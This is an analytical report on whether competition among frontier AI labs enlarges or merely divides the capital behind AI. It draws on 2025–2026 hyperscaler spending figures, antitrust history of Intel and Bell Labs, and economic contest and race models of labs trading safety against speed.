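# Does competition bring more capital into frontier AI, or only divide it?

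## The dispute and the sums involved

A small number of companies compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, lists the five labs with the most computing power at the end of 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. People disagree about whether this rivalry makes AI advance faster, and much of the disagreement is about money. Concretely, the question is whether the best AI system today would have more or less computing power behind it if the five had been one lab from the start.

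A single lab would have had all the computing power, but the total might have been smaller. In 2025 no lab was far ahead. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip normally used as the unit of comparison, and that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million. Suppose the leading lab holds a third of the five labs' combined computing power. A merged lab with the same total would have three times as much as that leader, so competition puts more computing power behind the best system only if it has more than tripled the total. This comparison slightly understates the benefit of competition, because labs learn from each other's work and the leader therefore benefits somewhat from chips it does not control. It also assumes that a merged lab would put everything into one system, which is unlikely.

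In this report, the frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time, including unreleased ones. Frontier inputs are the chips, electricity, data and skilled work used to build them. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, chips and power plants. Much of it comes from hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet. Morgan Stanley counts 11 hyperscalers and Synergy Research counts 21, according to Platformonomics' yearly tally of this spending, *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. A counterfactual is what would have happened without the rivalry, for example under one dominant lab. Nobody can observe it, so exact spending figures alone cannot settle the dispute.

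### How money becomes capability

The hyperscalers pay for most of their building with profits from older businesses such as advertising, software and retail, and they have begun to borrow as well. Meta (2026) reported that its operations brought in $115.8 billion of cash in 2025 and that it raised another $29.9 billion in long-term debt. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to draw on, so they depend on investors and on what they earn from their models.

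The money then goes into chips and power. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports from Alphabet's earnings call that about 65 percent of the company's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The rest went to data centres, with lives of seven to 40 years. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI rents most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company, while Anthropic rents from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI. So a dollar invested in OpenAI may well go to Microsoft as rent and help pay for chips that Microsoft owns. This arrangement is changing. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein,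 2026) cites Anthropic's securities filing, which describes plans to lease its own data centres, buy some of its equipment directly and secure dedicated power generation.

In the last step, a lab uses the chips, along with data and its researchers' work, to run experiments and train models. Much of the original money never reaches this step. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers combined, and that the five leading labs together probably used less than half. DeepMind cannot use much of the computing power Google owns, because Google rents it out or assigns it to other internal work, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains. Labs also sell their models through partner clouds, and they may be unable to move that capacity to research,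 according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

Hyperscaler spending is therefore only a rough measure of frontier inputs. It includes computing power that the frontier labs don't use, and the labs' share has been growing because OpenAI and Anthropic have added computing power faster than the world as a whole.

### Three accounts of the spending

On the zero-sum view, competing labs divide or redirect a fixed pool of money, chips and talent, and use some of it to duplicate each other's work. The frontier therefore moves no faster than it would under one leader.

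The mobilization argument holds that competition increases the total capital going into frontier AI. Fear of losing leads companies, venture investors and states to put in more money, and to support more chip and power construction, than a single dominant lab could have attracted. On this view, the extra investment outweighs what the rivals duplicate.

On the expected-profit view, the spending results from forecasts of AI revenue rather than from rivalry, so a single company with the same forecasts would have raised the money too.

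### Capital spending in 2025 and 2026

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent $416 billion on capital goods in 2025, up 66 percent from $251 billion in 2024, according to Platformonomics. All four plan to spend far more in 2026, and during the year each either raised its plans or exceeded early estimates of them. The table compares the 2025 figures with the 2026 guidance that Fitzgerald collected in January and at the end of October.

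| Company | Spent in 2025 | 2026 plan, as of January | 2026 plan, as of October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $134.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $91.5 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $118 billion | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $72.2 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| All four | $416 billion | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

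By the end of September the four had spent more than $515 billion of the 2026 money, $210 billion of it in the third quarter alone. Spending was already growing at this pace before 2026. Epoch AI fitted a curve to the quarterly spending of the same four companies and Oracle from mid-2023 to the end of 2025 and found growth of 72 percent a year.

SpaceX plans to spend up to $88 billion in 2026. Adding this to the upper end of the four companies' plans gives the $828 billion that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. Klein estimates that these five companies and Oracle were together spending at an annual rate of $1 trillion in the third quarter of 2026. Across the whole economy, he puts business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings at 2.5 percent of US output in that quarter, compared with an average of 1.3 percent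 from 2009 to 2024.

Totals for the same companies in the same year can also differ. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) cites a Bloomberg count that put the four companies' 2025 spending at $359 billion, which is $57 billion below the Platformonomics figure. Finance leases, long leases that work much like buying on credit, probably account for part of the gap. Microsoft acquired $29 billion of equipment that way in 2025. Epoch AI found that Microsoft includes the full value of a new lease in its capital expenditure, while Meta includes only the repayments and Alphabet reports only cash purchases. Comparisons between years are reliable only when both figures come from the same count.

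Not all of this spending is on AI. Amazon's total includes warehouses, trucks and satellites, and its cloud division accounted for $96.5 billion of the $134.7 billion in 2025. Alphabet's servers also run Search and YouTube. None of the companies discloses the exact share spent on AI, although all name AI as the main reason for the growth in spending.

### Spending, venture funding, commitments and announcements

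News reports often list capital expenditure alongside other large sums, and readers add them up. Marciniak (2026) warns in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that venture investment, corporate capital expenditure and public research funding are different statistical categories, and that mixing them can make AI investment look more exceptional than it is.

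Venture funding is money that investors put into young companies in return for a share of ownership. In 2024, the latest year with comparable figures, it was smaller than the big companies' capital spending. Marciniak cites a Stanford estimate of $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI that year, when the four big companies spent $251 billion on capital goods. The more serious problem with adding the two is that some money may be counted twice. Labs spend much of what they raise on renting chips, and OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to computing power for 2026. If the company renting out those chips bought them in the same period, its capital expenditure already includes the purchase.

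By late October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had signed contracts committing them to pay more than $3 trillion in the future, according to a Bloomberg count summarised in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). The total comprises $1.3 trillion in leases that have yet to begin and $1.9 trillion in other orders. Some of the leases run for 30 years, so the total is a poor guide to spending in any one year. It also includes commitments unrelated to data centres, such as content deals at Alphabet and Amazon.

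The total in Alphabet's filing, for example, combines different kinds of obligation. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, breaks it down into $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, including chips, servers, electricity and video rights, and $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that have not started. Alphabet has also given $98.5 billion in backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment, which it will owe only if those companies fail to pay. A server ordered for 2028 is already among Alphabet's commitments and will enter its capital expenditure when it arrives, so adding today's commitments to forecasts of later spending counts that server twice.

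Leases can also make capital expenditure look too small. Meta holds a 20 percent stake in data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will rent the buildings once they are ready. Other investors hold the rest of the Louisiana project, and Meta treats its payments for the site as a running cost. The data centres add to the pool of capital even if they never appear in Meta's headline capital expenditure.

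Public announcements are the weakest evidence of the four. They include the non-binding yearly guidance in the table and looser statements, such as Amazon's expectation that it will spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. Companies also revise their plans both up and down. In late 2024 Microsoft slowed its building, gave up leases on data centres that would have drawn gigawatts of power, and told investors that its spending growth would slow. A quarter later it reversed that guidance. The trillion dollars of spending that several banks expect in 2027 is a forecast based on such statements.

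Capital expenditure is the best of these measures for comparing one lab with five, because it comes closest to counting chips and buildings that exist. Commitments show how far ahead companies have bound themselves to spend, and how hard it would be for them to stop.

### What turns on the answer

The dispute bears on proposals to reduce competition between labs, such as mergers, truces in which labs agree not to race each other, and agreements to slow development. If the zero-sum view is right, a merger would combine the labs' inputs and they would duplicate less work, so the frontier might well move faster. If rivalry attracts much of the capital, the same merger would reduce the total, and a credible truce could slow AI without any limit on chips or training, because labs would have less reason to buy them. On the expected-profit view, neither a merger nor a truce would change spending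 much as long as revenue forecasts held. A slowdown agreement would cut spending only to the extent that it lowered those forecasts by delaying products. Fitzgerald makes a similar reservation in passing when he says the four companies will likely spend a trillion dollars in 2027, barring some serious "pacing" of the AI market.

The views differ on four points, and the spending totals don't settle any of them. One is why spending rises. Between January and October 2026, the four companies raised their spending plans for the year by about $80 billion to $100 billion. They could have done so because they feared rivals, because customers wanted more than the companies could supply, or for both reasons.

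Another question is whether extra money increases the supply of chips and power or only bids up the price of what factories and grids can already deliver. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, which suggests that money is not always what is scarce.

The views also differ on how much of the divided capital labs spend repeating rivals' work, and how much of that loss they recover by learning from each other.

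Any increase in capital that competition brings will last only if investment continues, because servers have a working life of six years and then need replacing. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more cash than they took in.

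## The case that competition divides a fixed pool

In 2021 a group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic. Anthropic's investors may have given it money that would otherwise have gone to OpenAI, in which case the same total now pays for two research programmes. People often assume that the split sped up AI by giving OpenAI a rival. If it did so through funding, OpenAI must have raised more money than it would have without Anthropic.

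On the zero-sum view, a frontier model needs a large sum in one place, so labs that share the available funding may each be able to afford only a smaller model than a single lab could. Competition may also reduce total funding, because it cuts profit margins. Suppose a lab could build a model for $50 billion and, as a monopolist, earn $80 billion from it. If a rival's model or a free open-source one halves those earnings, the lab loses $10 billion. Investors who expect this will invest less and want their money back sooner. Supporters of the view can also point to Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T, as a case where a single laboratory drove progress across a whole field.

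Splitting an AI group divides its researchers as well as its money. In *Is there an analysis of the common consideration that splitting an AI...*, a question on the online forum LessWrong, a user lists arguments for and against the idea that a split speeds up AI progress. Two groups that used to cooperate may move faster because they now race each other, but they may also get less done in total once they work apart. The user illustrates the second point with the extreme case in which every researcher works alone. The user expects rivalry to speed up scaling, the fairly predictable engineering of making systems larger, but to slow chance discoveries such as a new way of building AI. Competing labs may also stop publishing their research sooner, which would slow everyone else. The user offers these points as intuitions and asks whether anyone has evidence.

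### Intel without AMD

Some evidence for the argument about margins comes from computer chips. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) estimates how fast Intel would have improved its PC processors without its main rival, AMD. Goettler and Gordon modeled how the two companies choose prices and research spending and how customers decide when to replace their chips. They fitted the model to data on prices, market shares and processor speeds from 1993 to 2004, then removed AMD. In the model without AMD, Intel improved the best available processor 4.2 percent faster, but prices were 50 percent higher and consumers were worse off by about $12 billion a year despite the better chips.

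In the simulation, Intel innovates faster without AMD because processors last for years. A monopolist competes mainly with the chips it has already sold, and in 2004 replacements made up 82 percent of PC purchases. To sell to the same people again, Intel has to offer something clearly better, and without AMD it keeps more of the profit from each upgrade. Intel spends $1,672 million a quarter on research and development as a monopolist, while the two companies together spend $830 million when they compete.

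Competition here shrinks the pool by half, while the zero-sum view requires only that competition divide it. But when Intel alone spends twice as much as the two companies did together, progress is only about 4 percent faster. If rivalry did double spending on AI, the effect on the frontier could be similarly modest.

The result also depends on the market. In the same model, two companies innovate faster than one when customers care a lot about quality and little about price, or when first-time buyers arrive quickly enough that upgrades matter less. Two companies also innovate faster than a monopolist when each can learn a moderate amount from the other, but slower when they can learn a lot or nothing.

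AI labs mostly charge by subscription or by use, so their customers don't own an old model that competes with the new one. A monopoly lab could keep charging for last year's model, so it would have less need to improve it. That makes AI look more like the markets where competition helps, though not clearly so. When Goettler and Gordon assumed that chips lose quality with age, so that chips already sold compete less with new ones, innovation fell more with two companies than with one. Their study is good evidence that competition can shrink research spending, but much weaker evidence that it does so in AI.

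*Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) applies the argument about margins directly to AI, though its main subject is whether the growth of AI leads to cleaner electricity. In the basic model, one developer chooses how capable a system to build by weighing revenue against the cost of energy. In an extension, two developers choose their systems' capability and then their prices. Competition lowers each developer's return on extra capability because the two share the market and because revenue rises more slowly with capability when both are scaling up. Each therefore becomes more sensitive to energy costs and has less reason to scale.

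In a large enough market, however, both developers still push to the frontier. In one of Gui and Dai's calibrated cases, this happens once the market's potential passes $170.5 billion. They consider a market of that size plausible, given that AI investment in the United States reached about $286 billion in 2025. Their model also covers a single period and includes no reward for arriving first, so it leaves out the fear of losing a race that the mobilization argument relies on.

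### Would an earlier break-up of Bell have slowed progress?

Bell Labs developed the transistor, the solar cell, the communications satellite and the Unix operating system, and its work earned nine Nobel Prizes and four Turing Awards, the highest honour in computing. Its parent, the Bell System, provided more than 85 percent of American local and long-distance telephone service and held 82 percent of the market for telephone equipment. Bell Labs' record alone can't show whether the field would have moved faster with more competitors, but two antitrust settlements offer a partial test.

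In the first, from 1956, Bell agreed to license all its existing patents for free. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compares later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on closely matched patents from other companies, and finds a lasting increase in innovation. The working-paper version (2017) put the increase at 17 percent and attributed it mainly to young and small companies. Other people could evidently do things with Bell's inventions that Bell was not doing itself.

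However, the increase came only outside telecommunications. Within the industry, free patents were of little use to other telephone makers because Bell still controlled access to customers. According to VoxEU's *How antitrust enforcement can spur innovation*, Bell's local telephone companies connected only telephones made by its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric.

The second settlement removed that obstacle. In 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional companies that could buy equipment from anyone. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares patents in the technologies Bell worked on with patents in similar technologies it did not. It estimates that the break-up raised patenting by American inventors in Bell's fields by 19 percent, or 1,065 patents a year between 1982 and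 1990. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 7 to 31 percent.

Bell's own patenting fell by 24 percent, but the number of its most important patents did not. Research spending in the industry also jumped after the break-up, which suggests that companies were doing more research, not just patenting more of it. Watzinger and Schnitzer conclude that an earlier break-up would have brought more innovation.

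They also found that inventors in Bell's fields tried a wider range of technical approaches after the break-up. This counts against the LessWrong user's guess that competition favours predictable engineering over new ideas. A later article, *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T* (Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2023), gives an example of a monopolist holding back an invention. Bell Labs developed an answering machine in 1934, but Bell's managers kept it from the public because they feared that people would use the telephone less. A company that already dominates a market gains less from a new product if it replaces the company's existing sales.

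The comparison with AI has limits. Patent counts measure how many inventions companies make, but they are a poor measure of how advanced the best system is. The break-up also separated Bell's local networks from its other businesses rather than creating two rival Bells. Schnitzer and Watzinger expect similar benefits today only where a company controls something its competitors need, as Bell controlled the local lines, and competitors are ready to enter. A dominant AI lab might fit that description if it held most of the available chips. The Bell case therefore undermines the claim that concentration was good for telecommunications research, but it doesn't show that splitting an AI lab in two would speed up its work.

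### How a race can speed up a fixed pool

Research spending rose in telecommunications after the break-up, but in the chip simulation it was lower with two companies than with one. Two economic models from 2026 describe how labs use their resources but take the amount as given, as the zero-sum view does. In both models, competition still makes AI arrive sooner.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of a catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. In the model, when more companies share the same industry-wide pool of resources, each devotes a larger fraction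 of its share to speed, so total spending on speed rises even though the pool has not grown.

The model assumes that companies see enormous value in being first and accept that AGI could cause a catastrophe, according to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work. A catastrophe would hurt every company, whichever one caused it, so staying out of the race gives a company little protection, while joining gives it a chance of winning. With enough competitors, companies keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

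A rise in total speed advances the frontier only if the companies don't lose too much of it to duplicated work. Suppose a single company has 90 units of computing power and uses 45 for capability and 45 for safety. Now suppose three companies split the same 90 units evenly, and each uses 25 of its 30 for capability. Total capability work rises from 45 units to 75, but no company does more than 25. If the three pursue different ideas and any of them might make the decisive discovery, the total is what matters, and AGI probably comes sooner. If they all repeat the same work, the industry gets no further than one company with 25 units, and the single company with 45 would have been faster.

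Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each company more resources always makes AGI's expected arrival earlier. If competition also attracted new money, it would speed up AI both by enlarging the pool of capital and by changing how companies use it.

### Gan's model of the final months

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. Its model covers the period from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab's computing power doubles every six months whatever the lab does, and the lab chooses only what share to use for capability research. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

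The pace of progress is proportional to how useful the current AI is for research, multiplied by the square root of the computing power used for it. Quadrupling that computing power therefore only doubles the pace, and a lab that uses a smaller share of its computing power for research loses less time than one might expect. A lab that cuts this share from 50 percent to 25 percent finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18.

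A lab might hold back because delay makes AI safer. Safety research continues during the delay, and what it teaches lowers the danger at every later stage. Gan measures the value of one more month, V, by how much it reduces the total risk of catastrophe accumulated over the period. Labs keep slowing down until the value of another month falls to a certain hurdle, which depends on whether they are racing:

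- Under a common rule that sets one research share for all labs, the hurdle is V = r.
- For labs that race, the hurdle is V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here r is the rate at which labs discount future gains, 0.25 percent a month, and N is the number of labs. κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the racing hurdle is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent a month, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

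The racing hurdle is higher for two reasons. First, each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, so it wants three times the benefit before it will slow down. This accounts for the Nr term. Second, a lab that arrives earlier takes some of its rivals' chance of winning the prize, which is worth a lot to that lab but adds nothing to what the three can win together. This accounts for the larger term. Economists call this kind of rivalry a contest.

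The table gives Gan's results for different cases.

| Case | Share of computing power used for capability research | Months between the milestones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 |
| Three labs, common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 |
| Three labs, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 |
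| Three labs, common rule | 0.06% | 69 |

The number of labs and their computing power are the same in the 18-month and 69-month cases. The difference comes entirely from how much of that computing power goes to customers and how much goes to research.

These figures describe a scenario that Gan does not present as a forecast. The 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs use half their computing power for research, and chose the value of κ to produce that share. The model shows how much more slowly labs with these beliefs would go if they did not have to race, but it therefore can't show that rivalry is what makes real labs devote so much to research.

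The 69-month figure depends heavily on those beliefs. If delay did not make AI safer, a common rule would not slow the labs at all. The labs in the model also gain nothing from serving customers before the end of the period. In reality, better AI systems bring in revenue before then, which would give even a lab without rivals a reason to hurry. A real monopolist would probably use far more than 0.06 percent of its computing power for research.

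### What the zero-sum view has to add

Even if the pool of capital is fixed, competition could change the pace of AI progress by changing how labs spend it. The zero-sum view also depends on the premise that rivalry doesn't shift enough of the pool into capability research to make up for dividing it.

Gan's model can show how the two premises work together, with one adjustment. In the table, each added lab brings its own computing power, so going from two labs to three does not split anything. But Gan's formula for arrival dates also works when labs split a fixed amount of computing power. Suppose one lab uses half its computing power for research and finishes in 18 months. If three labs instead split that computing power equally and each uses half its share for research, each takes about 25 months. The split therefore slows the frontier, as the zero-sum view predicts.

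That result assumes that a single lab would use as large a share for research as the three rivals do, but in Gan's model it would use a smaller share. With only one lab, the racing hurdle falls to r, the same as under the common rule, so the lab would take 69 months to reach the second milestone. Three labs splitting the same computing power would reach it more than three years earlier, even if they learned nothing from each other and each repeated all of the others' work.

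If three equal labs split a fixed pool and learn nothing from each other, each must put more than three times as large a share of its resources into capability research to outpace a single lab with the whole pool. If the single lab used 10 percent, each of the three would need to use more than 30 percent. But if it used more than a third, the three could not catch up even by using everything they had. The threefold increase in research resources needed to offset a three-way split can come from a larger total, a larger share for research, or a combination of the two.

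Labs can also draw on computing power they do not yet use. If rivalry led Google to give DeepMind chips that it now rents to other companies, more computing power would go into frontier AI without anyone building a new chip. Defenders of the zero-sum view would then have to show that a single dominant lab would have claimed those chips anyway.

The view is most convincing if a lab without rivals would already put most of its resources into capability research. The evidence from past monopolists is mixed. Bell shelved an invention that threatened its existing business, while Intel, in the simulation without AMD, had to keep improving its processors because its customers already owned the old ones. A lone AI lab's choice would depend on how much it could earn from better models and how dangerous it thought hurrying would be.

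## The case that rivalry enlarges the pool

The models of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and of Gan give each lab a certain amount of money or computing power and work out how it will use them. The mobilization argument is about where that amount comes from. It has four steps:

1. A company whose existing business is at risk from AI spends more on AI than the expected profits of the project alone would justify.
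2. Investors and companies that can't get a large stake in the leading lab, or don't want to depend on it, fund its challengers.
3. Suppliers of chips, power and buildings add more capacity when several customers compete for it than when one customer buys everything.
4. Total investment is therefore higher than a single dominant lab could have raised.

To conclude that the frontier moves faster, supporters also need the extra investment to outweigh what the rivals duplicate.

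Economists have written most about the first premise. The second depends on whether the money that Amazon and Google put into Anthropic would otherwise have gone to OpenAI. Amazon and Google might have refused to invest in OpenAI because Microsoft already backed it, or OpenAI might have had no room for them. In either case, their money added to the total. Venture investors also can't move much more money into AI from other fields, because AI already receives 87 percent of venture funding (Lichtenberg 2026, *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*). Most further growth therefore has to come from new money entering venture funds.

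Some of the backers are also suppliers. The *Annual Economic Report 2026* from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, describes chip makers and hyperscalers buying shares in AI labs, while the labs commit to buying chips or computing power for several years. *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) describes a few companies passing the same money around until it comes back to them as orders. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab and the lab spends it on that company's chips. News reports will list a $10 billion investment and a $10 billion order, although nobody else has invested any money. But the lab does get the chips, so frontier inputs grow if the chip maker would not otherwise have made them.

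The rationale for the third premise is that a supplier who builds a factory for one customer has nobody else to sell to if that customer changes its plans, and the customer can use this to push down the price. Having several buyers reduces both risks. A single lab could reassure suppliers by signing long contracts, but it might not want to.

### How a lone AI company would build

The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital opens its essay *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* by asking how quickly you would build data centres if you knew that AI would change the world as much as the internet did, and yours was the only company developing it. Sequoia's answer is "You would take your time." You would wait for some revenue, see how liquid cooling performs, put power plants in the right places, and avoid committing to several years of spending while the technology is still changing.

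Sequoia argues that the big cloud companies can't hold back on AI spending, because AI threatens the $250 billion market they have to defend. Each time Microsoft raises its spending, Amazon has a reason to follow, and vice versa. Shortages add to the pressure, since any land, power or labour that one company passes up may go to another. Smaller companies fear that if they wait, they will never get another chance. Sequoia adds that overbuilding may even be rational for the largest companies, because it keeps out competitors that could not survive big write-offs.

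This is the clearest statement of the first premise, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the fourth. The lone company spends slowly by choice, not because it can't raise the money, and it may spend just as much in the end. Sequoia writes that "the CapEx debate is a debate about speed, not about magnitude." If a lone company would spend $100 billion a year for six years and rivals together spend $200 billion a year for three, the total is the same, but the rivals have more chips at every point until the end of the sixth year. Spending the money earlier could be enough to speed up frontier progress. Some of the benefit would be lost, because equipment bought earlier also goes out of date earlier. Sequoia mentions industry experts who expect that nobody will train two frontier models in the same data centre, since the chips will be obsolete by the time the first is finished.

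Eiswert (2026), a fund manager at T. Rowe Price, goes further in *Why the AI capex cycle is built to persist*, describing heavy spending as the hyperscalers' dominant strategy, meaning their best choice whatever their competitors do. He considers the spending "a competitive necessity" because a company that pulls back risks losing control of the next major computing platform. Goswami agrees that investing heavily is the dominant choice for any large firm and calls the situation a strategic trap.

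These are outside readings of the companies' incentives, and executives' emails are better evidence of their motives. The two accounts also differ on whether Amazon's spending depends on Microsoft's. In Sequoia's, Amazon spends more because Microsoft has spent more. If heavy spending is a dominant strategy, Amazon would spend heavily even if Microsoft held back, since it could then take the market. A truce in which each company held back as long as the others did might work if Sequoia's account is right, but every company would have a reason to break it if heavy spending is dominant.

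### A contest for $300 billion

Economists often study this kind of rivalry with a simple contest model. Suppose n companies compete for a prize worth V, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending, X. Losers get nothing back. A company that spends x can expect to make V × x/X − x.

It will keep adding money until one more dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly a dollar. That happens when V(X − x)/X² = 1. If the companies are all alike, X is n times x, and the condition gives two results:

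- Each company spends V(n − 1)/n².
- All the companies together spend V(n − 1)/n.

The table shows what happens when the prize is worth $300 billion.

| Companies | Each spends | All spend | Prize minus total spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $0 | $0 | $300 billion |
| 2 | $75 billion | $150 billion | $150 billion |
| 3 | $67 billion | $200 billion | $100 billion |
| 6 | $42 billion | $250 billion | $50 billion |

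Total spending rises with the number of companies, as the mobilization argument predicts. But each company spends less, because its chance of winning is smaller. If companies learn nothing from each other, the best system among six companies will be less advanced than the best among two, even though the six spend $100 billion more in total.

The model can also show why a company with an existing business spends more. Suppose the winner gains $200 billion and the loser loses an old business worth $100 billion. Winning is then $300 billion better than losing, so two such companies spend $75 billion each, compared with $50 billion each if they had no old businesses to lose. An even chance of gaining $200 billion or losing $100 billion is worth $50 billion on average, so after spending $75 billion, each company expects to be $25 billion worse off than if there had been no race. It still enters,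 because staying out would cost it $100 billion.

However, the model does not produce the escalation that Sequoia describes. If both companies are spending $75 billion and one doubles that to $150 billion, the other's best response is to cut its own spending to about $62 billion, because winning has become too expensive. A company gains from matching its competitors only while the competitors' combined spending is below a quarter of the prize, and with three or more equal companies it is already above that level. Heavy spending isn't a dominant strategy either, since the best amount depends on what the others spend. A spiral requires another assumption, such as a scramble for scarce land and power, or companies that take each other's spending as a sign that the prize is bigger than they thought.

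The zero in the first row of the table is the model's most obvious weakness. A lone company in the model spends nothing because it can collect the prize without spending, whereas a real company would have to build the AI system before selling it. So the model can't show how much rivalry adds to what a single lab would have spent. With five equal labs, each spends $48 billion, for a total of $240 billion. If a lone lab would have spent $100 billion, rivalry more than doubles the pool but leaves each lab with less than half of what the lone lab would have spent. Rivalry puts more money behind the best system only if the lone lab would have spent less than $48 billion, or if the five labs learn a lot from one another.

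The model also assumes that the prize stays the same size when more companies compete for it, but price competition could shrink it. In the model, two companies competing for a $300 billion prize spend $150 billion in total. If a third company joins and the prize falls below $225 billion, total spending falls. With six companies, total spending is lower than with two if the prize falls below $180 billion. Those who cite profit margins in support of the zero-sum view are arguing that this has happened.

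### Replacing your own product

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow gave a reason why a monopolist might invest less in new products than a newcomer would. A monopolist that introduces a better product loses the sales of its old one and gains only the difference, while a newcomer has no old sales to lose.

Suppose a lone lab earns $40 billion a year from its current model and could earn $60 billion from a better one, a gain of $20 billion. Suppose also that a newcomer with the better model would earn only $30 billion a year, because competition would lower prices. The newcomer still has more reason to build it, since it would gain $30 billion a year and the lab would gain $20 billion. Bell's decision to shelve its answering machine fits this pattern.

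Arrow's monopolist doesn't expect a newcomer. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out in 1982 that a monopolist who faces one has much more at stake. If the newcomer's success would leave the old lab earning only $10 billion a year, building the better model first is worth $50 billion a year to that lab, the difference between $60 billion and $10 billion. The threat raises the lab's incentive to invest from $20 billion to $50 billion, which is more than the newcomer's $30 billion.

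This is the best theoretical support for the first premise. One credible challenger could be enough to make a dominant lab spend heavily, so the argument doesn't require several labs of equal size. That weakens the case for having many competitors. It also means that a lab that dominates its own country might behave like a competitor if it feared a foreign rival.

### Does each company spend more or less?

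Two models from 1979 and 1980 cover research races in which a company has to discover something before it can collect the prize. A delayed prize is worth less, so even a lone company has a reason to spend, unlike in the contest model, where it would spend nothing.

In the first, *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), Glenn Loury assumed that each company pays for its research once, at the start, and that spending more makes a discovery more likely in any given year. He found that once there are at least two companies, each additional competitor leads the others to invest less, because they are less likely to earn back their investment. The discovery still comes sooner on average because more companies are looking for it.

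In 1980, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption, so that companies pay as they go and stop paying when somebody wins. Each company then spends more when it has more competitors, because the race is likely to end sooner. A company that speeds up therefore expects to pay the higher cost for a shorter time, and it has less to gain from waiting for a later discovery.

Suppose the prize is worth $300 billion, companies discount future money at 10 percent a year, and spending $4 billion gives a company a success rate of 10 percent a year. Spending four times as much only doubles that rate.

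| Companies | Each invests at the start (Loury) | Each spends per year (Lee and Wilde) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $30 billion | $15 billion |
| 2 | $37 billion | $30 billion |
| 3 | $31 billion | $38 billion |
| 6 | $20 billion | $47 billion |

In Loury's version, three companies together invest about three times as much as one, so each invests about as much as a lone company would. With six, each invests a third less. In Lee and Wilde's version, each of six companies invests three times as much as a lone company. Other assumptions would change the amounts, but once there are two companies, adding more would still reduce each company's investment in Loury's version and increase it in Lee and Wilde's.

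AI companies' spending on salaries and short-term rental of computing power resembles Lee and Wilde's running costs. Their spending on data centres and long leases resembles Loury's sunk costs, because they can't get the money back if a rival pulls ahead. Five large companies have already signed for $3 trillion in future payments, which suggests that much of the spending is sunk. If so, additional labs probably raise total spending while lowering what each one spends.

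### The BIS model of the AI race

*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), by a BIS economist, is the most direct attempt to quantify an AI contest. It models companies that compete for a few dominant positions in a market where the winners take most of the revenue. Each company counts all the revenue it would win, including revenue taken from the others, but society gains only from what AI adds in total, so the companies invest more than would be best for society.

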